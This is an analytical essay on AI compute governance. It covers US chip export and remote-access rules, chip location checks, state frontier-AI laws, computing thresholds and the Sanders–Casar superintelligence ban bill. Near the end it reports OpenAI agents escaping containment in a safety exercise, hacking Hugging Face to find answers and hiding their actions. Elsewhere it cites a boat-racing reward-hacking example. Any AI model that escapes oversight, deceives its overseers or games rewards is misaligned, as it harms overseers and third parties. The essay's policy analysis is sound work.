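South Korea made websites identify the people who posted on them. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a similar rule that would have required cloud companies, which rent out computing power over the internet, to identify their foreign customers. The proposal was one of a series of American controls on the chips that train and run AI models. The first, in October 2022, restricted sales to China, mainly for military reasons. By November 2026 the controls covered data centres anywhere in the world that rent large numbers of chips to Chinese companies.

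### Why governments look to chips

Training a large AI model takes data, algorithms and a great deal of computation. Anyone can copy data and algorithms, but computation comes from physical chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs). *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim, Haydn Belfield and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons why chips are a good point of control. A big training run is hard to hide, because it takes thousands of chips in a building that uses as much electricity as a town. A government can keep chips from a buyer by stopping the delivery. Officials can count the chips and the operations they perform. Production also depends on very few companies. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all the most advanced ones, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that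 print their finest circuits.

American export law covers many foreign-made chips if their makers used American technology, so a shipment from Taiwan to Shenzhen can need an American licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes the rules under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Act delegates unusually wide power to BIS, exempting it from the normal duty to consult the public before making a rule and barring most ordinary lawsuits against its decisions.

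### The rules of 2022 and 2023

On 7 October 2022 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began to require licences for sales of advanced AI chips to China. It said China was using such technology to build advanced weapons, speed up military decisions and commit human rights abuses. Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor- and Supercomputer-related Export Controls and End-Use Controls* (2022) notes that the rules applied only to exports to China and other highly controlled countries. They covered every buyer in China, from weapons laboratories to video game studios, because American officials believed the Chinese army could get technology from civilian companies.

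The stated aim was therefore mainly military, but officials had also described a wider one. Three weeks earlier Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, had said that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies.

The 2022 rule covered chips that reached two thresholds, one for computing speed and one for how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips. Nvidia's A100 reached both. The company soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which computed just as fast but exchanged data more slowly, so it needed no licence.

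BIS revised the rule in October 2023. It dropped the test on data links and relied mainly on "total processing performance" (TPP), a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The A800 now needed a licence, and even Nvidia's best gaming card was fast enough to be covered. BIS also began requiring licences for sales of advanced chips to more than 40 other countries, to stop Chinese buyers from obtaining them through middlemen. Sales to companies with headquarters in China needed a licence wherever the chips were delivered. The controls now covered, for example, sales to a university in Vietnam or a Chinese company's office in Dubai.

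### Identity checks on cloud customers

None of this stopped a company in Shanghai from renting chips it could not buy. BIS had advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that export rules did not apply to providing computing power over a network, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

A plan to identify cloud customers already existed, but it was a response to hacking. In January 2021, on the last full day of his first term, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities, because foreign hackers were renting American servers to attack targets in the United States. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI called for a second requirement, that cloud companies report foreign customers who trained a large AI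 model that could help with cyberattacks.

The January 2024 proposal combined the two. Cloud companies would record each foreign customer's name, address, means of payment, email address, phone number and IP addresses, and make sure that their foreign resellers did the same. A company has to ask every customer to find out which ones are foreign, just as a website has to check adults' ages to keep out children.

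The government was adding supervision of AI development to a measure against hackers, although the stated aim barely changed because both orders mentioned cyberattacks. A hacker who rents a server for a week under a false name has little in common with a laboratory that spends months and millions of dollars training a model. BIS had not completed the rule when Biden left office, and Trump then revoked the 2023 order.

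### The worldwide rule of January 2025

A week before Biden left office, BIS issued its widest rule yet. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* describes a new worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips. The rule also covered the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of AI models trained with more than 10^26 operations, if the developer had kept the weights private.

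Eighteen close allies could buy chips fairly freely. Most other countries, including India, Poland and Switzerland, could import only limited quantities without special approval. BIS wanted to stop smuggling through third countries and to keep the most capable models in places whose security it trusted. The second aim went well beyond denying chips to an adversary's army, because it meant the United States was deciding how much computing power most of the world could have.

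On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with the AI diffusion rule, the Trump administration told its officials not to enforce it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. The chip industry and several allies had protested against the rule. It is one of the few controls on computing that a government has withdrawn before anyone had to obey it, but the withdrawal resulted from a change of president rather than a legal limit.

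That August the licences acquired a new purpose, raising revenue, which nobody had mentioned in 2022. Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the US government 15% of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in return for permission to make them. The payments do not make the chips any less useful to an army. The 2018 Act also forbids the government from charging a fee for a licence application.

### The remote access rule of November 2026

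BIS finally dealt with rented chips in a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Its press release (BIS (2026)) said the rule would stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. The rule itself, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), calls the change "a logical extension of existing controls".

An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data centre, in any country, that will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold for "significant" is 12 million TPP (total processing performance), according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), and data centres count together if their owner has linked them to work as one. This is about 760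 of Nvidia's H100 chips at their published speeds.

The rule also applies when a data centre changes customers. A company in Malaysia that lawfully bought chips to serve local banks needs a licence before it rents 800 of them to a company in Beijing. Data centres that already had such customers had 90 days to get a licence. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule makes "contestable" assertions about whether some of those earlier arrangements were legal.

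BIS sensibly exempted commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people, because they do not pose the same threat. The limit of 12 million TPP is harder to justify as a way to keep Chinese companies from training advanced models. It equals about 760 H100s, which would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations at 40% of their top speed. The rule is also meant to stop companies from running advanced models, which takes fewer chips, but a limit this low will also affect many ordinary businesses.

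Data centres must now find out who directly or indirectly owns their customers. This requirement revives part of the 2024 proposal by other means, but it concerns company ownership and applies to a much narrower group.

The controls now also cover exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS sees a high risk that buyers there will pass chips on. American companies can still ship to their own data centres in these five countries if the exporter files reports. The commerce secretary can add more countries after consulting either the secretary of state or the national security adviser. The list of dangers still begins with weapons, but now includes "algorithmic theft" and "weaponized disinformation".

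### Location checks and the defence bill

Smuggling chips is a simpler way round the controls than renting them. At a Senate hearing in early December, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged that people were smuggling computers containing its chips into China. A few days earlier, Nvidia had announced that cloud providers outside the United States that specialise in renting out its chips must use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that shows where each chip is. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 chips and that BIS uses its records in audits.

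The tool relies partly on communication delay, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). A server in a known place sends a message, and the distant machine replies at once. Light in a fibre-optic cable travels about 200 kilometres in a thousandth of a second, so if the reply arrives within two thousandths of a second of the message being sent, the machine is no more than about 200 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay a reply to make a chip seem farther away but cannot make it seem nearer, provided that the reply comes from that chip. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by the research centre CSET that this kind of check is accurate to about 20 miles at best. A check with that accuracy can distinguish Malaysia from China, but not Singapore from the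 Malaysian city across the strait.

Congress may soon make such checks compulsory. In July 2026 members moved to put three bills on chips into the annual defence bill, and China objected that they would threaten global supply chains (Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, describes what the bills would do:

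- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips and their equivalents to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. It would also address remote access, and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.
- The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips shipped abroad.
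- The MATCH Act would restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking machines, and give allied countries 150 days to bring in matching controls.

A vote on these measures would give the controls a decision by elected legislators, which they have mostly lacked. The vote would not test the controls very closely, because few members will vote against the entire defence budget over a clause on chips. The phrase "at least 18 months" also sets the earliest date on which the ban can end, whereas a sunset clause would set the latest.

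*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March. It gave the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" that could reveal whether someone had illegally diverted a chip. The department could choose software, hardware or periodic inspections. Rehman objects that an owner who knows when inspectors are coming can move the evidence, which seems right. But a government learns less about lawful customers from inspections than from a permanent electronic check.

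### What each control would show or stop

Suppose a Malaysian company owns 2,000 H100s and secretly rents half of them to a Chinese laboratory. A location check would find nothing wrong, because every chip is where it should be. If the company instead shipped the chips to Shenzhen, the check would either show that they had moved or get no response from them, which is also a warning.

Usage reporting would have a better chance of exposing the rental. The company's records would show who paid and that one customer used 1,000 chips for three months. An official could estimate how many operations the customer performed, but could not tell whether it was training a chatbot, designing a drug or simulating a warhead, because usage records, like phone records, leave out the content. To find out, the official would have to see the customer's code or data, which would be much more intrusive.

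A hardware limit could stop the work altogether. Engineers could design chips that run only with a signed permission that an authority renews every week or month, or chips that cannot connect to more than a set number of others. The authority could then switch off a smuggled chip, but it could also switch off a lawful customer's chips over a trade dispute. Anyone who stole the signing key could do the same, a danger that *Keys Under Doormats* described for encryption.

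The programmer Vitalik Buterin suggested a partial remedy in *d/acc: one year later* (2025). Large AI chips would need weekly signatures from three international bodies, and each signature would work for every chip or for none. Nobody could then use the system to punish a single company, but it would also be useless against smugglers.

Nvidia opposed hardware limits in an August 2025 statement against "kill switches" and back doors in its chips. Chinese officials had just summoned the company to explain whether the chips it sold in China contained any. Foreign customers have reason to prefer chips that no other government can turn off.

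### The safety case for controlling computation

Export controls are meant to keep chips from an adversary. Sastry and colleagues have the wider aim of managing the risks of powerful AI, whoever builds it. They think control over computation could help governments in three ways. Officials could see who is able to train the most capable models, and prepare before a model is released. They could direct computing power towards beneficial uses, such as safety research. And they could enforce rules, for example by denying chips to a company that ignores them. Some recent laws on AI developers already use the amount of training computation to define which models they cover.

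The argument is strongest for the largest models, because only a few companies can afford to train them. A government could watch perhaps a few dozen data centres and leave everyone else alone. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that computation is a crude measure of danger, since a small model trained on biological data might be riskier than a large one that writes poetry. They also recommend safeguards, warning that badly designed controls could invade privacy and concentrate power.

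Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with risks from advanced technology, wants governments to limit the computing used for AI, as well as monitor it. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025) he argues that nobody should yet build an AI system that is autonomous, general and more capable than people, because nobody knows how to control one. He proposes hard caps of 10^27 operations for training a model and 10^20 operations a second for running one, backed by security features in the chips. About 100,000 H100s at full speed would reach the cap on running a model, and would reach the training cap in 116 days.

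An inspector can apply a cap before the model exists, which is an advantage over a rule about dangerous behaviour. But the numbers are only a guess at where the danger begins, so the cap may be low enough to stop useful work or too high to prevent harm.

### The case against

Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher who co-founded the teaching group fast.ai, answered proposals of this kind in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He compares an AI model to a general-purpose tool such as a computer or a pen, whose maker cannot guarantee that nobody will misuse it. He would therefore regulate what people do with AI and leave its development open. He argues that strict licensing would give governments and a few large companies full access to the most powerful models and leave everyone else with restricted versions. In his view, those with full access would be best placed to abuse the technology,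 and few others would be able to resist them.

Howard's point about power is convincing, and the 15% payment shows how quickly a government can start using a licence for its own purposes. But his remedy works less well if a single misuse could kill a great many people, because punishing the user afterwards would come too late.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a more practical objection in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that trying to keep powerful AI in a few hands is fragile, because the cost of a given level of ability keeps falling and a single leak can defeat the policy. They prefer resilience, which means strengthening defences against attacks, such as software security and the screening of orders for synthetic DNA. These defences help whether or not the attacker used AI.

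The fall in the computation needed to train a model is a serious problem for any cap. Suppose the amount needed for a particular ability drops to a third each year, close to the pace Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024). A model that takes about 32,000 H100s three months to train today could be trained in the same time on about 130 of them in five years. To keep that ability out of reach, officials would have to extend their checks from the largest data centres to universities and medium-sized companies, and later to enthusiasts at home. Controls that only delay an ability while others prepare for it would not need to grow this way.

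Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI to change society over decades, which would leave time to build defences. AI has advanced so quickly since they wrote that this is now a risky assumption. Resilience is still worth building, but it may not be in place by the time it is needed.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers how far surveillance might have to go. He compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. A nuclear bomb needs materials that are very hard to make, but Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have built one from glass, metal and a battery. Cities could not survive even if only one person in a million wanted to use such a bomb.

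Bostrom concludes that a world with such a technology could protect itself only if governments could reliably stop nearly everyone from using it, and could cooperate to do so in every country. In his most extreme example, everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, and software and human monitors check the video and audio for signs of forbidden work. He claims that this might be better than the alternative under some conditions, but he does not recommend building it now and says that it could make tyranny easier.

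One reply is that the argument shows only what might be justified if a black ball existed. Any official can say that the next invention may be one, so the possibility alone cannot satisfy a test of necessity. The economist Bryan Caplan had already argued in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008) that a worldwide totalitarian government might last indefinitely, because it would have no foreign rivals to outperform it or shelter its critics. Surveillance strong enough to prevent one catastrophe could therefore cause another. It would also have to be nearly universal to work, since a country that watched only its own people would reduce their freedom without stopping a laboratory abroad.

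Supporters of chip controls can make a more modest version of Bostrom's argument. If the danger depends on tens of thousands of specialised chips, a government can watch the chips instead of everybody. Acting early might make wider surveillance unnecessary. This holds only while dangerous models need that much hardware, so the falling cost of training matters to both sides.

### Which steps were scope creep

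The 2023 revision mostly closed gaps in the 2022 rule. Nvidia had designed the A800 chip to fall just outside that rule, and a control on chips for China has little effect if a middleman in another country can send them on. The revision required more people to get licences, but for the same reason as the original rule.

The remote access rule also closes a gap. If the aim is to deny computing power to Chinese weapons designers, it doesn't matter whether the chips they use are in Shanghai or Singapore. The FCC reasoned similarly when it extended American wiretap duties from phone lines to broadband. The low limit and the longer list of dangers are harder to justify as closing a gap, and the duty to investigate customers' owners could easily be used for other purposes, such as enforcing sanctions or tax law. Location checks are also close to the original aim, as long as officials use the results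 only to find diverted chips.

The January 2025 rule went beyond the original aim by limiting sales to countries that nobody accused of threatening the United States. Congress had never chosen this change, but it was not what Koops calls creep, which happens unnoticed, because BIS published the rule with its reasons and people objected loudly. The customer checks proposed in 2024 fit Koops's description better, since they added the supervision of AI to a measure against hackers. The 15% payment departs most clearly from the original aim, because it used a national security licence to raise money.

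These judgements depend on measuring the controls against their military aim of 2022. If the real aim was Sullivan's "as large of a lead as possible", almost any restriction on foreign computing would serve it. Morrison Foerster describes the controls as part of an effort to limit Chinese companies' access to computing power "for military and civilian purposes". Neither aim would justify Aguirre's caps, which would also apply to American companies and need a separate law.

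## Laws on frontier AI developers and proposals to ban superintelligence

The laws that California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed for AI developers are much milder than Aguirre's caps. They use computing power or revenue to decide which companies must publish safety plans and report accidents, and they do not limit model size. They are too new to show how they will be used later, but their wording gives some idea of how far their use could expand. A bill introduced in Congress in September 2026 would go much further and ban some AI systems.

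### Four developer laws

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Senate Bill 53 on 29 September 2025. Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025) describes it as the first frontier AI safety law in the United States. The law addresses "catastrophic risk". Its text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evades its developer's or user's control, or carries out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human supervision.

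The Act regulates two tiers of developers. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. It must publish basic facts about each new model, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and not mislead anyone about catastrophic risks. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also has annual revenue above $500 million. It must also write, publish and follow a safety framework, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally.

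The state can seek up to $1 million from a large developer that breaks its own framework, but the developer decides most of what the framework contains. The developer can also change the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. This leaves officials little room to add duties and lets developers drop them fairly easily.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* named New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, then a bill, as a possible second major state law. New York has since enacted it, and an office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers. Illinois followed with SB 315 in July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls it the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers.

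| Law | Whom it covers | Main duties | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with most duties only for those with revenue above $500 million | Safety framework, reports on new models, incident reports within 15 days, protection for whistleblowers | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers, with revenue above $500 million | Safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours | January 2027 |
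| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Similar duties, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 | January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | All providers of such models in the EU, with extra duties above 10^25 operations | Technical documentation and a copyright policy; above the threshold, also risk assessment, security and incident reports | August 2025 |

### The veto of SB 1047 and the EU's delays

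California's legislature had passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. According to *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), it would have required developers to submit plans for preventing "critical harms", such as mass casualties or more than $500 million of damage, and to take reasonable care to avoid them. The attorney general could have sought damages from a company whose failure to take reasonable care caused such harm.

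Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected that it applied only to the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations but has no general duty of care.

In July 2026 the EU also postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, through an amendment called the Digital Omnibus. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. By then, the Act's rules for general-purpose models had already applied for almost a year.

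In both cases, politicians retreated because they had come to think the burden was too heavy or the timetable too short, as happened with the worldwide chip rule of January 2025. Neither retreat resulted from a limit written into the law.

### Who can move the threshold

SB 1047 would have let a state agency reset the computing threshold by regulation from 2027. SB 53 leaves changes to the legislature. Every year, starting by 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions. It must consider whether a company could tell before training a model that the law would apply, and whether outsiders could check.

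This is a firm limit on delegated power, but legislators expect the law to grow. They wrote in the Act's findings that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". Such legislation would extend the law openly, by a vote. Courts must also interpret the Act liberally to further its purposes. The Act has no sunset clause, although the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed.

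The Act restricts the sharing of information less tightly than it defines its terms. It lets the attorney general or the emergency office pass incident reports and whistleblowers' reports to the federal government or to "appropriate state agencies", but it does not say for what purpose. If an AI agent steals from bank accounts, the state's financial regulator ought to hear about it. But nothing in the clause would stop an agency receiving a report from using it in an unrelated dispute with the company.

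The EU's law is more flexible. The European Commission can raise or lower the threshold of 10^25 operations by a delegated act, which takes effect unless Parliament or the member states object. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, and a company whose model is above it can argue that the model is not one. The Commission must evaluate the whole AI Act by August 2029 and every four years after that.

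The Commission's power to change the threshold lasts five years from August 2024, then renews automatically for another five unless Parliament or the Council objects. A sunset clause would instead end the power if nobody acted. The revival of the message-scanning exception in July showed how much can depend on which side has to assemble a majority.

A federal bill from 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would give Congress more control. It would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy for AI systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. The energy secretary could propose a different definition of these systems, but according to CongressDocket, Congress would have to approve it. LegisTrack reports that the programme would end after seven years unless renewed.

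Within those limits, the programme would include a much more intrusive power to demand developers' code, training data and model weights. According to the text on Congress.wiki, the secretary would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight within 360 days, so work on a successor to the temporary programme would begin almost at once. That work would cover "potential nationalization" as a way to prevent or manage superintelligence.

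### How a fixed threshold widens by itself

A law can also come to cover more companies without any change to its text. Suppose a chip performs 4 x 10^14 useful operations a second, about what an H100 achieves at 40% of its top speed, and rents for $2 an hour. A training run of 10^26 operations then takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs about $139 million. Very few companies would spend that much on one model.

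If the price of computation falls by 30% a year, the same run will cost about $97 million after one year, $23 million after five and less than $4 million after ten. The EU's threshold is a tenth as high, so reaching it would cost $14 million now and a little over $2 million in five years. By then, universities and medium-sized companies could be training models that legislators had associated with the world's richest laboratories.

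Critics of SB 1047 made this point, and its sponsors responded by adding a second test, so that the law covered a model only if its computation also cost at least $100 million. In the example, models at the threshold would begin to be exempt after one year. After five years, $100 million would buy about 4.3 x 10^26 operations, so the law would still apply only to the biggest spenders.

SB 53 uses the developer's revenue instead. In five years a start-up with $23 million to spend could become a frontier developer, but it would owe only the lighter duties, and the Act's civil penalties apply only to large developers. A supermarket chain with revenue of $600 million that trained the same model would owe the full set. It would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks even if the model did little besides predict how many lettuces to order. (A narrow forecasting program would escape,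 because the Act covers only models designed for general use.)

That is a minor burden, but the same automatic widening would matter much more if the threshold triggered a licensing requirement or a ban.

### How dangerous models slip below it

Better algorithms cause the opposite error. If the computation needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today will take about 3.3 x 10^25 next year, below California's threshold, and about 4 x 10^23 in five years. With the same fall in prices, the training run would then cost less than $100,000. The threshold could cover the supermarket but miss a small laboratory whose model was good at designing pathogens.

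In the month Newsom vetoed SB 1047, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to work through a problem before answering. Its results improved the longer it worked, but computation used while answering does not count towards a training threshold. A smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many leading models at mathematics and coding, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold.

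They also doubt that anyone can define training computation clearly. Developers use one model to write practice material for another, so a legislator must decide whether to count the computation that produced the material. When a training run fails and restarts from a saved copy, the legislator must also decide whether to count the lost work. A company might also use a model above the threshold to discover a more efficient design, then train a dangerous successor below the threshold.

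SB 53 partly settles this by counting the computing used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as for the original training run. But Illinois or New York could settle the remaining questions differently, and a company could then have duties in one state for a model that another state's law doesn't cover.

This uncertainty can make a law more intrusive. Companies have an incentive to stay just under the threshold, which gives regulators a reason to inspect the training records of those that claim to be below it.

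### Governance misspecification

*The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, gives a general account of these errors. Legislators often cannot write their real purpose into a rule, so they use a proxy that is easier to measure. A rule is misspecified when the proxy fails to serve the purpose. The idea comes from AI research, where developers once wanted a program to win a boat-racing game but rewarded it for scoring points, and it drove in circles collecting points and never finished the race.

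The article's legal example is a rule against vehicles in a park, which the philosopher H. L. A. Hart made famous. The rule is overinclusive if its purpose is to protect visitors from diesel fumes, because it also keeps out vehicles that produce none. It is underinclusive if its purpose is to stop loud music, because people can still carry speakers in.

Congress made the second kind of mistake in the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992. It expected people to copy music on digital tape recorders, so it required royalties on digital recording devices. But the Act's definition of digital music excluded recordings stored on computer hard drives. The law became obsolete in less than six years, with the arrival of the Rio, an early MP3 player that copied files from a computer. Record companies sued the Rio's maker, and a federal appeals court held that the Act did not cover the player.

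The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes people who use a computer "without authorization", a phrase that could cover sharing a password with a spouse or checking social media at work. Prosecutors charged several people for breaking a website's terms of service or an employer's computer rules before courts narrowed the phrase's meaning. Those prosecutions are close to scope creep because officials applied the law to conduct Congress didn't have in mind, whereas the tape-recorder law failed without anyone trying to broaden its use.

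An imperfect proxy may still be the best choice. A speed limit stops some safe driving and permits some dangerous driving, but it is easier to follow and enforce than an instruction to "drive safely". A computing threshold has the same advantage because a company can estimate the size of a training run before it begins, while people may not know whether the model is dangerous until someone tests it. The threshold is therefore easier to defend as a reason to test a model than as a reason to ban the model.

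### Regulating companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that a law should apply to a developer based on characteristics of the company, such as whether it spends more than a set amount each year on AI research or computation. American regulators already supervise banks and insurers this way, because financial products change too quickly for each to have its own law. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that five to ten American companies develop frontier systems.

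A company could not then avoid supervision by releasing a small but powerful model. The law could also deal with dangers that are not tied to any one model, such as an employee who sabotages safety software or steals a secret algorithm. It could also apply while a model was still in training, when its abilities are hardest to measure. Ball and Ramakrishnan think the main task of regulation at present is to find out how serious the risks are, and their argument is strong for that task.

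A law that covers only developers who spend above a fixed limit should give the government some warning of a dangerous ability, because large companies will probably develop it first. The law is weaker for preventing harm, because a small company that modifies a model somebody else has published may spend almost nothing, so the law will not keep the ability from spreading. The limit also becomes outdated as companies' budgets grow.

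Regulating companies also risks scope creep. An official who oversees a whole company, rather than one model, can find reasons to ask about its staff, customers or politics. A company-based law would therefore need a narrower list of purposes than a model-based law to give the same protection. SB 53 combines the two approaches by using computation to identify frontier developers and revenue to decide which of them owe the heavier duties. A federal discussion draft, summarised in *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Rep. Trahan's office, also defines frontier developers and large frontier developers separately.

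### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

On 23 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence permanently. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the bill defines superintelligence in two ways. The first definition covers any system that outperforms people at most kinds of mental work, and the second covers any system that could devise and carry out a plan to destroy humanity or strip it of power.

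The first definition seems to have narrowed during drafting. An earlier summary from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered any system that could "match or exceed" people across "a broad range" of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Today's leading models arguably already meet that description.

The bill would also pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, the same threshold as the EU's and a tenth of California's. The pause would begin at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Because the pause has no end date, Congress could prolong it for years by failing to fund the department, or a president could do so by leaving its posts empty, without any vote to extend it. After the pause, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell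 advanced AI.

A separate ban on "superintelligence precursor characteristics" has attracted the most criticism. The bill defines these as any that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and another is the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds the abilities to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans and to modify the system's own functions.

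Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of these traits, including inside a company. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

### Would it criminalise today's AI?

Reason, a libertarian magazine, argues that it would, relying mainly on the sponsors' words. In their press release, the sponsors said that current models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get around restrictions to hack into computers, both of which are listed traits. The magazine also cites a November estimate by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as in an earlier period. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research.

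On the wording Reason quotes, this seems right. Doubling the pace of progress may not count as "greatly" accelerating research, but the bill also covers systems that automate it. The trait of deceiving humans may cover even more systems, since a model that can bluff at poker can deceive people. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI and spoke warmly of medical breakthroughs. But the precursor ban does not depend on a model's size, so it could apply to systems that the pause does not cover.

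The word "possess" could extend the ban from laboratories to anyone who has downloaded a capable model. The criminal penalties cover recklessness as well as intent. A student who did not know that a model could break into computers would probably be safe from prosecution, but a security researcher who had tested it for that ability would not, even though defenders use the same ability to find flaws before criminals do.

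The sponsors have a serious reason for banning early signs of superintelligence. A law that applied only once a system could overpower its makers might be impossible to enforce. On this view, the bill is meant to catch some of today's systems. Sanders told reporters that if the industry's leaders admit they are losing control, it is irresponsible to let them make their products more advanced. Casar objected to companies setting safety commitments according to their own tolerance for risk, which he said "is not how this works in any other industry".

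They could also point to a recent incident. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find answers to their assignment. The agents tried to hide their actions and acknowledged to one another that they were breaking their instructions. The incident makes it hard to dismiss deception and hacking as distant possibilities.

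It supports strict containment and outside control of the largest laboratories more clearly than it supports a ban on possession. The bill already provides for a pause, charters and approval before public release, so under a necessity test its sponsors would have to explain what the precursor ban adds. They could answer that a small model may also be dangerous, but a ban on models that give substantial help with biological weapons would still be much easier to justify than a ban on models that can deceive. The sponsors' earlier summary also said the new agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which suggests developers might be able to repair some systems instead of destroying them.

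The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that shares the sponsors' concern, praised them for taking superintelligence seriously but favoured "a more measured approach", Roll Call reported. In November Casar suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI, and thought it might win Republican support. The original bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and does not define it. A narrower bill would have to define the term, because an ordinary coding assistant also speeds up AI research when an AI engineer uses it.

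### An order that renames AI

President Trump has made the term "superintelligence" more ambiguous. In September 2026 he said he would call AI "superintelligence" because the word artificial "makes it sound fake". An executive order of 29 September then directed federal agencies to call all AI "Super Intelligence". Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that the order leaves the legal definition of AI unchanged.

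An agency's fraud detection software may therefore appear in its documents as Super Intelligence, but the order does not give the agency any new power over such software or make a company a frontier developer. It also could not widen the Sanders and Casar bill, because a court would apply the bill's own definition of artificial superintelligence. The order may still confuse the public debate, because someone who tells a pollster that the government should ban superintelligence could mean a machine that might overthrow humanity or ordinary software, such as a program that sorts mail.

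## What the cases have in common and where they differ

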